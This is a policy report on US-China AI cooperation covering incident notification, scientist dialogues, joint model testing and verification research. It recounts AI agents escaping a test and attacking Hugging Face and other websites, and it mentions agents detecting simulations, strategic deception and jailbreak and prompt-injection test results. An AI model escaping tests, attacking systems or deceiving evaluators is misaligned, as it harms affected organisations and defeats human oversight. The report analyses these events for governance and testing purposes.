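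- what the receiver can do, such as blocking certain network addresses
- what the sender does not yet know, and when the next message will come

The last item is easy to leave out, but early reports of accidents are often wrong, and a government that sounds certain and then changes its story looks dishonest. Elmgren and Koh want a standard form that draws on existing categories, including those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They would keep accusations, intelligence and policy disputes out of the channel. A notice also doesn't need to give the model's test scores or explain how the model got past a security measure.

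How quickly an incident notice arrives depends on every step before it is sent, as well as on the link itself. Elmgren and Koh write that the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which they consider too slow for AI. But California's rule gives a developer 15 days just to tell the state about an incident. A practical target might be a first notice within six hours of the government learning about an incident, with most fields marked "unknown" if necessary, and daily updates until someone has stopped the system.

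Choosing which agencies should receive the reports is harder. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels easily disrupt military contacts. They describe one option that pairs the State Department and CAISI with China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. The State Department already runs a centre that has exchanged arms-control messages with Moscow since 1988. The centre's director is a diplomat and its deputy director is a senior military officer. In an AI version, the deputy could come from CAISI. On the Chinese side, the Cyberspace Administration could lead instead of the foreign ministry, which would get notices to technical staff faster.

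The two governments have so far taken a different approach. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the dialogue led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the place where the two countries can notify each other of threats. Neither man works with many people who can read a server log. Beijing is also 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so both ends need someone on duty all night.

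The receiver also has to know that a notice is genuine. A criminal or an AI agent could send a false warning that tells Beijing to disconnect an important network. On the 1963 hotline, each country delivered the code tapes for its own messages through its embassy in the other's capital, so outsiders could not read or fake messages. A modern desk could use digital signatures, which let the receiver check that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it. Officials should exchange the matching public keys in person, because a key that arrives by email may be fake. A valid signature does not show that the notice is true.

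Afterwards, the sender should explain what caused the incident and what has changed, perhaps within a month. This is Godek and Elmgren's fourth function, and it lets the receiver check the first notice. The review should stick to causes and repairs, since the officers who met after the 2001 collision got stuck on the legal dispute.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test, shows how a channel for reporting AI incidents would work under pressure. Hugging Face hosts models from many Chinese companies, so Beijing had a direct interest in knowing whether anyone had tampered with them. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage of it.

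| Date | What happened | What a notice could have said | What Beijing could have misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Nothing, unless the company had told the government about an intruder | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | An unidentified attacker has broken in; check models you downloaded | "Unidentified" as cover for an American operation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | A test went wrong at an American company; what we know about its reach | A convenient new story, four days after the first |
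| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | How it happened and what OpenAI has changed | A display of what American agents can do |

For nine days after the attack began, OpenAI had not established that its own agents were behind it, so even the best reporting law would not have produced an accurate notice on 12 July. A notice would first have been useful on 16 July, when it could have warned Beijing about possible tampering without naming a culprit.

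By the evening of 20 July, Washington could have sent something like this invented notice: "AI agents from a US company probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face of 11–13 July. They were in a test and had no instruction to attack. The company is containing them. We do not know whether the agents reached systems in China. Please check for the attached network addresses. We will send another message in 24 hours."

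The break-in probably would not have qualified for a notice under Elmgren and Koh's definition, because an incident at one company hardly calls for a large-scale response. The American proposal's wording about national security could cover it, but officials could argue about that for days. California's law might not have required a report, since nobody was hurt. Even if it had, and the reporting period had started on 20 July, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August. A rule based on unauthorised entry would have covered the attack once Washington had reason to think it might have reached computers in China.

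The true explanation was also hard to believe. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. If they had attacked a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders from a leading American laboratory, and that explanation would have sounded to them like a lie.

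In that version, the Chinese victim would also have known about the attack before Washington did. Beijing would then have to send the first message, attaching the attacking addresses and asking whether an American company recognised them. A channel that only lets each side report its own incidents would miss this case. Elmgren and Koh are right to exclude accusations, but a neutral form for asking "Is this yours?" could have led someone to check OpenAI's logs before 20 July.

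Later incidents make the example less hypothetical. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI also acknowledged its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article quotes researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in November that if agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

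### How far the 2026 channel has got

Each government's text of the September agreement has only one sentence about the channel, as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. China's commerce ministry confirmed the plan on 28 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

Progress after that is hard to see. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as a future U.S. proposal. According to EconoTimes, Bessent's November speech gave no start date and did not explain how the two sides would handle alerts. On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details should follow within days. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent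 says*, published the next day, mentions no progress on the channel.

By early December 2026, about ten weeks after the agreement, neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly named a desk for the channel, defined an incident or announced a test message, though some of this work may be going on in private. In 1963, the Americans and Soviets had a working hotline roughly ten weeks after signing their agreement, but they had settled the machines and codes before they signed. Washington and Beijing appear to have left almost every such decision for later.

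## Keeping scientists in contact outside government

Officials who want to warn each other about AI incidents first have to agree on what their terms mean, and people outside government can start on that without waiting for a summit. American and Chinese scientists and former officials kept meeting between May 2024 and September 2026, while their governments held no formal talks on AI.

Scientists at unofficial talks can speak more freely than officials because they don't commit their governments to anything. If an American official says that Washington might accept a limit on some kind of AI, Beijing may treat the remark as an offer. If a professor says the same thing, the White House can ignore it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Pugwash Conferences* explains that participants in the conferences, the best-known unofficial talks of the Cold War, spoke as individuals. Such talks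 are of little use unless somebody in power listens to the participants when they get home.

By May 2024, Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, had counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. The count doesn't include later meetings, such as a Track 1.5 session in Beijing in August 2026 where Chinese agencies and American participants were due to discuss AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Even a higher count wouldn't show that anyone in the participants' home countries paid attention to the talks.

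### How an argument about missile defence reached Moscow

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement, signed by Albert Einstein and other scientists, that asked scientists to meet and help prevent nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how it grew into an invitation-only network whose members hoped to pass ideas quietly to their governments.

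One of those ideas was a limit on anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists came to think that these defensive weapons would speed up the arms race and make war more likely. Suppose two rivals have 200 missiles each, and one builds a defence that can stop 100. The other can restore its threat by building 100 more. The defended country also has more reason to attack first. If it destroys 120 of its rival's original 200 missiles, its defence can stop the remaining 80. The rival knows this, so in a crisis it may fire before it loses its missiles.

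*Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) recounts that in 1964 American scientists made the case to Soviet colleagues for a treaty to limit missile defences. At that year's conference in Udaipur, India, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist who led the Soviet group, still argued that his country should have defences (British Pugwash, 2025). *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* (Rani) reports that the head of the Soviet delegation, probably the same man, was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after this change thought that informal meetings in between had changed his mind.

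Conferences alone gave the scientists too little time for this kind of persuasion. In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) concludes that they needed smaller groups. One was a Soviet-American study group. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side from 1962 until the project ended in 1975.

The scientists still had to get the argument to the Soviet leadership. Some Soviet participants had personal or institutional links to top leaders. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defences while a Soviet military official argued against it, and political leaders noticed the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group. In the 1972 treaty, each country accepted a limit of two defended sites, which they later cut to one. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

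The American scientists came to Pugwash with their argument against missile defence already worked out. Soviet scientists could have read it in American journals, but the articles there were about why missile defence was bad for America. In person, the Americans could explain why it was bad for the Soviet Union, and try again when the first attempt failed. An AI dialogue may not need a new idea either, since it can give a Chinese researcher several chances to question an argument that an American has already published.

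### How much the meetings caused

Kubbig gives Pugwash and the study group much of the credit for the change in Soviet policy. Rani, who relies largely on a history by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, is less sure and considers two explanations about equally likely. In the first, Soviet leaders had concluded that missile defence would never work, so they lost very little by signing a treaty they wanted for other reasons. In the second, they still had hopes for the technology and gave it up partly because the scientists' argument convinced them. The scientists were crucial only if the second explanation is right.

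There is little evidence to decide between the two. Rani found hardly any record of scientists appealing directly to Soviet leaders, who could also have heard the argument from American officials. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, point out that many relevant sources are still classified and that an informal channel's influence is hard to assess in any case. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) suggests that officials might have wanted the treaty anyway because it served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once.

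Rani also chose this case because it looked like a big success, so it can't show how often such dialogues change policy.

Some Western critics accused Pugwash scientists of serving Soviet policy, and Moscow did try to use the conferences for propaganda. But on missile defence, Soviet scientists came to accept the American view. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* also concludes that the West influenced the East more than the reverse.

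If the scientists did sway the decision, they did so when Soviet leaders already wanted some kind of arms agreement. People who run AI dialogues can have a proposal ready for a time when leaders want an agreement, though they can't create that time themselves.

### Scientists who publish statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) come closest to Pugwash today. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first. The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes four meetings:

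| Meeting | What the scientists called for | Whom they met |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Global action on safety research and governance | Nobody mentioned, but it came just before an intergovernmental summit |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its developers, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Senior Chinese officials and company heads |
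| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification | Policymakers, including a former president of Ireland |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety checks, red lines that others can verify, AI designed to be safe from the start | Senior Chinese officials and technology executives |

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, lists a fifth session in London, but the organisers' website does not. The essay also places Bengio at the Shanghai session, where the organisers mention Geoffrey Hinton instead. Shanghai is therefore the latest session with good evidence.

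The Chinese signatories include Xue Lan; Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; and Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The Americans include Russell, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. So the dialogues have reached people who build frontier models as well as academics.

It is much harder to show that anyone acted on the statements. The organisers say that officials in Beijing expressed enthusiasm for the red lines, but this may have been politeness. There is no public sign that either government has adopted the list, and a separate campaign, *Red Lines*, is still asking governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026.

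### A glossary of military AI

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a security studies centre at Tsinghua have run a quieter dialogue on military AI since October 2019. Gardels writes in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* that John Allen, a retired American general, led the American side in the early years and Fu Ying led the Chinese side. China Focus counts twelve rounds, which continued through the pandemic and two changes of American president.

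The most concrete product is a glossary. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams began with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that each country's agencies had already published instead of trying to agree on a single definition of each term. This is quicker, and a diplomat needs to know what the other side means by a word even when the two disagree. The glossary came out in August 2024 and was updated in January 2026, according to China Focus.

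Supporters can also point to the two teams' agreement, reported by Brookings in April 2024, that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi's statement followed that November, so the dialogue could have influenced it. But the official Geneva talks could have done so too, and both governments had obvious reasons to want the principle without anyone's advice. The dialogue may have made a useful but modest contribution by showing officials that the other side would accept the principle.

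### Writing down what scientists agree on

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, Britain, commissioned a regular review of the evidence on AI risks. China and the United States signed the summit's declaration. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the review, told China Daily that the aim was "to build a shared evidence base" for decisions about AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, including China, and three international bodies each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The panel gives technical feedback and does not endorse any policy, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to take part.

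The review has readers close to Chinese policymaking. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited it in May 2026 when arguing that the two countries should manage AI risks together, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao used the review's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risks) to suggest an agenda for the official dialogue. A shared list of risks is useful to officials who have to write an agenda, though neither example shows a government changing a rule.

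The Singapore Consensus sets out priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first version in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. After a second meeting in May 2026, Casper and Mindermann (2026) revised it with other researchers in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. New priorities include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from open models. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving each agent only the access it needs.

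Chinese contributors came from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a state-linked research academy. American contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. All took part as individuals. Government AI institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea also sent people, but the list of contributors includes no US government body, although CAISI's testers would have been obvious candidates.

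It is unclear whether the consensus has changed what companies do. AI developers supplied many of the practices behind the principles for agents, so the companion report partly describes what some of them already do. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. An agreed research agenda can't give them those reasons.

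### Setting up a dialogue

**Host country.** Brookings and Tsinghua met in neutral countries, and Xiao recommends meeting online or in third countries so that people can talk frankly. But the IDAIS scientists met senior Chinese officials at their meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. None of their four meetings was in the United States, where they could have tried to see American officials. A series could hold most sessions in a neutral place such as Singapore and one a year in each capital.

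**Funding.** Private money lets talks continue when governments fall out. Two foundations, the Berggruen Institute and Minderoo, paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings, and the group that runs IDAIS takes no money from AI companies. The drawback is distance from policymakers. China Focus argues that the Americans in these dialogues mostly move in different circles from the people who brief Congress on AI strategy.

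The Brookings and Tsinghua teams sensibly kept their discussions confidential but published a glossary. Publishing who said what would drive away the people most worth hearing, but complete secrecy would leave donors and outsiders unable to judge whether the talks achieve anything.

**Participants.** Scientists can tell whether a proposed test would work, and former officials know what a minister could accept. Pugwash's leaders invited Western scientists from the left and the right, some with links to government, partly to answer the charge that the conferences were a communist front. An American AI delegation would also benefit from including someone who supports chip controls, because officials in Washington would find the delegation harder to dismiss.

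Asia Society describes responsibility for AI as split among many agencies, so a good proposal handed to government can reach five offices without any of them taking it on. Organisers should find a named official in each capital who wants the result before they choose the subject. For a shared glossary, China Focus suggests the national standards bodies, NIST in the United States and TC260 in China. The US Treasury and China's commerce ministry could also use the glossary in their own talks.

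### Signs that a dialogue is failing

The same people may keep meeting without reaching anyone new. Some repetition is necessary, since the head of the Soviet delegation changed his mind only after several conversations. According to the organisers' list, 19 of the 33 people who signed the IDAIS statement in Venice had signed an earlier one and 14 were new, which looks like a reasonable mix. The overlap between projects is more of a concern. Seven of the 14 members of the Singapore Consensus's steering committee have also signed IDAIS statements, so agreement between the two groups is partly agreement among the same people.

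Statements may also go unread. Six months after issuing one, organisers could check whether any agency, company or standards body has cited it, and ask the officials who received it what they did with it. If nobody can name a use, the next meeting should produce something else, such as a test method or a draft reporting form.

Travel problems can shrink a dialogue before anyone formally ends it. Xiao writes that researchers need to be able to take part without worrying that doing so will make later trips or academic exchanges harder. Organisers should record refused visas and declined invitations, and notice when an institution stops sending people. Replacing a missing laboratory scientist with another professor maintains attendance, but the dialogue still loses that scientist's knowledge.

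It is harder to tell when people attend but can't speak freely. China Focus notes that Western researchers sometimes wonder whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal view or the state's. Security clearances and company lawyers also limit what some Americans can say. Disagreement within a delegation is a good sign, as when the Soviet scientist and the military official took opposite sides on missile defence in 1967. If everyone from one country gives the same answer for two days, the organisers could try smaller groups or leave more time for unrecorded conversations.

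## Testing AI models jointly

Experts from two countries can agree on what would make an AI model dangerous and still disagree about whether a particular model is. To find out whether they do, they have to test the same model and compare results. Allied governments have been doing this since 2024, and on their first attempt they got different scores for the same model in school arithmetic.

### How two institutions run one test

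Suppose a British and a Japanese institute want to know whether a model will help people commit fraud. They would go through roughly these steps:

1. Choose a model and a risk. An open model is easiest, because each institute can run its own copy without asking the developer.
2. Agree on the tasks and on what counts as a safe answer.
3. Translate the tasks and have native speakers check them.
4. Fix the settings, such as the version of the model, the wording of the prompts, the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words.
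5. Run the test separately.
6. Grade the answers and compare scores. Human graders are slow, so institutes often use a second AI model as a judge and have people check its verdicts.
7. Settle the differences by exchanging code and records, reading the answers together, correcting mistakes and running the test again.

Two free software tools, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from Singapore, do some of this work. Both include many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and give testers a common way to package the tasks, prompts, settings and scoring rules so that another institute can repeat the test. Testers still have to choose the settings, and the first disagreements were about those choices.

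### A maths test with three different scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They have run three joint exercises:

| Exercise | Leaders | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | US, Britain, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading, general knowledge | 14 in the general knowledge test |
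| Published June 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 699 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and evading safeguards | 10 |
| Published July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (hacking) | Two unnamed models in the fraud and leaks part | 156 per language on fraud and leaks, plus hacking tests | 9 in the fraud and leaks part |

In the first exercise, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each maths problem and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples but got different scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports 96.4% for the American institute and 89.9% for Singapore's. The teams read the records together and traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way the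 software picked out its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

Scores on the reading test varied more. Britain's score was 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and America's 82.7. Nobody had made a mistake, but the Americans had spent more time improving their prompts and had told the model to reason step by step, while the other two gave it basic instructions.

The institutes chose these benchmarks to practise working together, knowing the tests were too easy to show much about a frontier model. Because the institutes were allies, they could treat a six-point gap as a bug, whereas rivals might have suspected an attempt to hide what a model can do.

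### Safeguards in ten languages

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, by at most 10 to 15 points. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks safely.

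The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and added warnings. The judge accepted the answer because of the warnings, but the human grader rejected it because the details would help the user go ahead with the test. If the institutes had relied on the judge alone, its errors could have hidden a ten-point difference between languages or created a false one.

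Law and culture also affected the grading. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Under those standards, some prompts that were meant to be malicious no longer were. Allies can probably settle this by email, but American and Chinese testers would have to decide whose law determines whether a request is harmful.

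### Agents that use tools

The third exercise tested how AI agents behaved when given simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction, or left out something the agent should have asked about. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed about 46% of the fraud and leak tasks on average and the other about 23%.

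Those figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, and sometimes if it couldn't work the tools. In English, agents made execution errors on about 30% of harmless tasks. Translation added more noise, because a tool could break if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool. The agent would then get a lower score in that language for a reason unrelated to safety.

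Two AI judges disagreed with human graders more often than in the second exercise, on 15% to 36% of tasks for one judge and 23% to 41% for the other, depending on the language. One task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified it as harmless. Part of the increase may come from a better method, which would mean the earlier figures were too low. This time the organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the human graders' main worksheet to avoid influencing their grading.

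People also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some agents showed signs of detecting that they were in a simulation, which is a problem for testers who want to know how an agent behaves outside one.

Britain led the hacking tests, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran them.

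### A new name and a first set of guidance

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

The network published its first guidance around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says testers should always grade answers in the same way but may use different prompts for different models to see each model's best performance. This distinction between grading and prompting would have helped in 2024. The paper also says testers should check an automated judge against human verdicts on a sample of answers.

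The guidance doesn't cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, or studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful, such as the test with eighty students described earlier. So 20 months after its launch, the network had written guidance for the simplest kind of test. It plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

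### American and British tests of company models

Open models are good for practice, but companies usually keep the most capable models closed. In 2024 the American and British governments agreed to share information and develop tests together. The Logic reports that the US AI Safety Institute reached an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that August, while its British counterpart had trouble getting access to models that eight developers had promised to let it check.

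The two institutes published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. In the second report, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best model they compared it with solved 35%.

By September 2025, OpenAI had described separate projects with the two institutes. The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the American institute looked for ways to hijack ChatGPT Agent. The American institute found two new security flaws, and an attack that combined them with other techniques worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This fix is better evidence of a safety benefit than a joint score, because the company changed its product.

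### China tests separately

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call China's absence from the network unfortunate. The network grew out of a statement that ten countries and the EU, but not China, signed in Seoul in May 2024. China also had no equivalent institute to represent it until its AI Safety and Development Association appeared in 2025. The US now looks unlikely to agree to China joining. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, says that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

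The Chinese association includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025, the laboratory tested 18 language models in seven areas of risk. It found biological and chemical dangers in most of them and signs that several might deceive people strategically. American government researchers have tested the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528. They found that it accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models, and that standard jailbreaks worked on it 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems.

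These tests are only loosely parallel, since nobody agreed on the tasks or settings. Given the six-point gap in arithmetic, there is little reason to compare their scores. No official American-Chinese joint test appears to have taken place.

A Chinese institute could still take a first step without joining the network. The data and metrics from the network's second exercise are public on Moonshot, and both models tested are open. The Shanghai laboratory could repeat the Mandarin part, have people in China grade the answers, and publish where their grades differ from those of the network's graders.

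### Competitors testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some outside safeguards so the tests could run, and they published the results that August.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at resisting attempts to override their instructions but worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while o3 behaved at least as well as Claude on most measures. Every model except o3 was sometimes too eager to agree with users.

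The companies swapped tests rather than running one together, so they had no common score to reconcile. Each company also knew best how to prompt its own models, and prompts alone had changed scores by more than nine points in the network's reading test. But a competitor's tests can expose a weakness that a company's own staff never thought to look for. The swap would be worth repeating before release, when a bad result could still delay a model.

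The need for privacy makes joint testing harder. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that testers need privacy as much as companies do, and that current methods are especially bad at protecting testers. A tester who sends secret questions to a model on a company's computers reveals them to the company, which could train its next model on them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives companies a more regular way to share information. Its members agreed in March 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Asia Society reports that Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency built a classifier that recognises dangerous nuclear questions and are sharing the method through the Forum. The Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations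 for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on weapons and hacking tests, also draws on government work, citing the network's language exercise.

### What competition law allows

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on prices or to hold back products together, and a safety agreement can look like either. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for using technical meetings to agree with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies' work on common technical standards, such as the shape of the filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

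By that logic, AI companies can probably share a test method or a warning about a new jailbreak, but they can't agree to cap testing at five weeks. An agreement to test for at least eight weeks is harder to judge, because it makes models safer and also delays them. A government could remove the doubt by requiring the eight weeks. It could also say in writing what companies may share, as American competition authorities did in 2014 for technical information about cyber threats.

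### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testers use a model only briefly and through the same interface as customers, whereas embedded evaluators work inside the company. Deeper access makes tests more accurate because testers may see the model's internal activity or learn what data it was trained on. However, it also creates more chances for someone to steal the model.

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors, but these may be no substitute, because an auditor who reads documents twice a year would see much less than an embedded evaluator.

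The pledges deserve the grade "announced" until an evaluator publishes something outsiders could not have found. The pledges' value depends on whether the company can dismiss the evaluators or block their reports. If it can, neither Beijing nor a competitor deciding whether to slow down would have much reason to believe the reports.

### Sharing how to look for dangers

In the *Foreign Affairs* article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) propose that the two countries share their methods of looking for dangers but not their findings. Testers could discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that try to break a model's safeguards, and how to run laboratory studies with harmless stand-ins for dangerous experiments. They would not share their exact prompts or the biological knowledge that makes an answer dangerous. On safeguards, Knight and Singer would allow talks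 about filters placed around a model but nothing that requires access to its inner workings.

MacCarthy and Schonander support the proposal, which is consistent with the advice to share a method for biological testing while keeping the questions secret. But the network's exercises suggest that methods are hard to separate from findings when testers want comparable results.

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory agree to stop a release if a model scores 80 or higher on a dangerous task, and keep their prompts secret. The three institutes in the reading test followed the same broad strategy, and their scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. If the two laboratories' scores fell at the ends of that range, one would stop the release and the other would go ahead, though both had followed the agreed method.

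Grading raises the same difficulty. The network advises testers to use the same scoring criteria, but the criteria for a question about a pathogen have to state what a correct answer contains. When scores differ, testers also need to read the model's answers to find out why. Sharing those answers is harmless in an arithmetic test, but in a weapons test they contain the information Knight and Singer want to withhold.

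Rivals could get round part of this by going through all seven steps on harmless practice tasks until their scores agree, and only then running their own secret tests. This practice would have caught Singapore's scoring problem, but it wouldn't catch a wrong answer in a secret set of questions. Rivals could also describe their secret questions without revealing them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, suggests explaining how testers built and checked a dangerous dataset, and giving invented examples where that is safe.

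A single cut-off score would still be a mistake. In ISED's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so a rival model that scores 87 isn't necessarily better. Laboratories that keep their prompts secret would need an even wider margin around the cut-off, and could agree to test further whenever a score falls within it.

Even allies have reasons to withhold information from each other. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the rest of the network, withhold others, and decide case by case on whatever remains.

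### When a government interferes

In June 2026, US officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. A month later, the network published its guidance, which builds on an American document about testing methods. So partners could still see American methods but apparently not new American findings, much as Knight and Singer recommend for China. But partners who see only a method can't check whether it gives sensible results.

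A government can also cut off access to a model. On 12 June, Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the government later lifted the restriction on Fable but kept Mythos limited to approved American users. A foreign institute could lose access in the same way halfway through a joint test.

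Partners can prepare for this by agreeing beforehand that each may publish its own results, and by keeping a full copy of the tasks, code and records in each country. It also helps if more than one member can lead. The reports on the network's second and third exercises name no American participant, and Singapore and Britain led the work. Continuing without the Americans would be much harder if the model being tested were a closed American one, because the other members would need permission from the company, and perhaps from the US government, to run it.

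## Sharing research facilities and developing verification methods together

When allied institutes tested AI models jointly, each ran the tests on its own computers. Rivals could go further and run a research facility together, and they could also jointly develop verification tools. Political leaders have shown more interest in shared facilities, but verification research is easier for rivals to start because it needs no new institution and little money.

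### A CERN for AI

CERN lets many countries use physics machines that none of them would build alone. People who want a large public AI laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI".

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European version. It would develop general-purpose AI that people can trust, study how models work inside, and build applications and hardware. Its members would be EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later on a lower tier, with less access to sensitive technology. University and company researchers would join open programmes, while in-house teams would handle work that needs tighter security.

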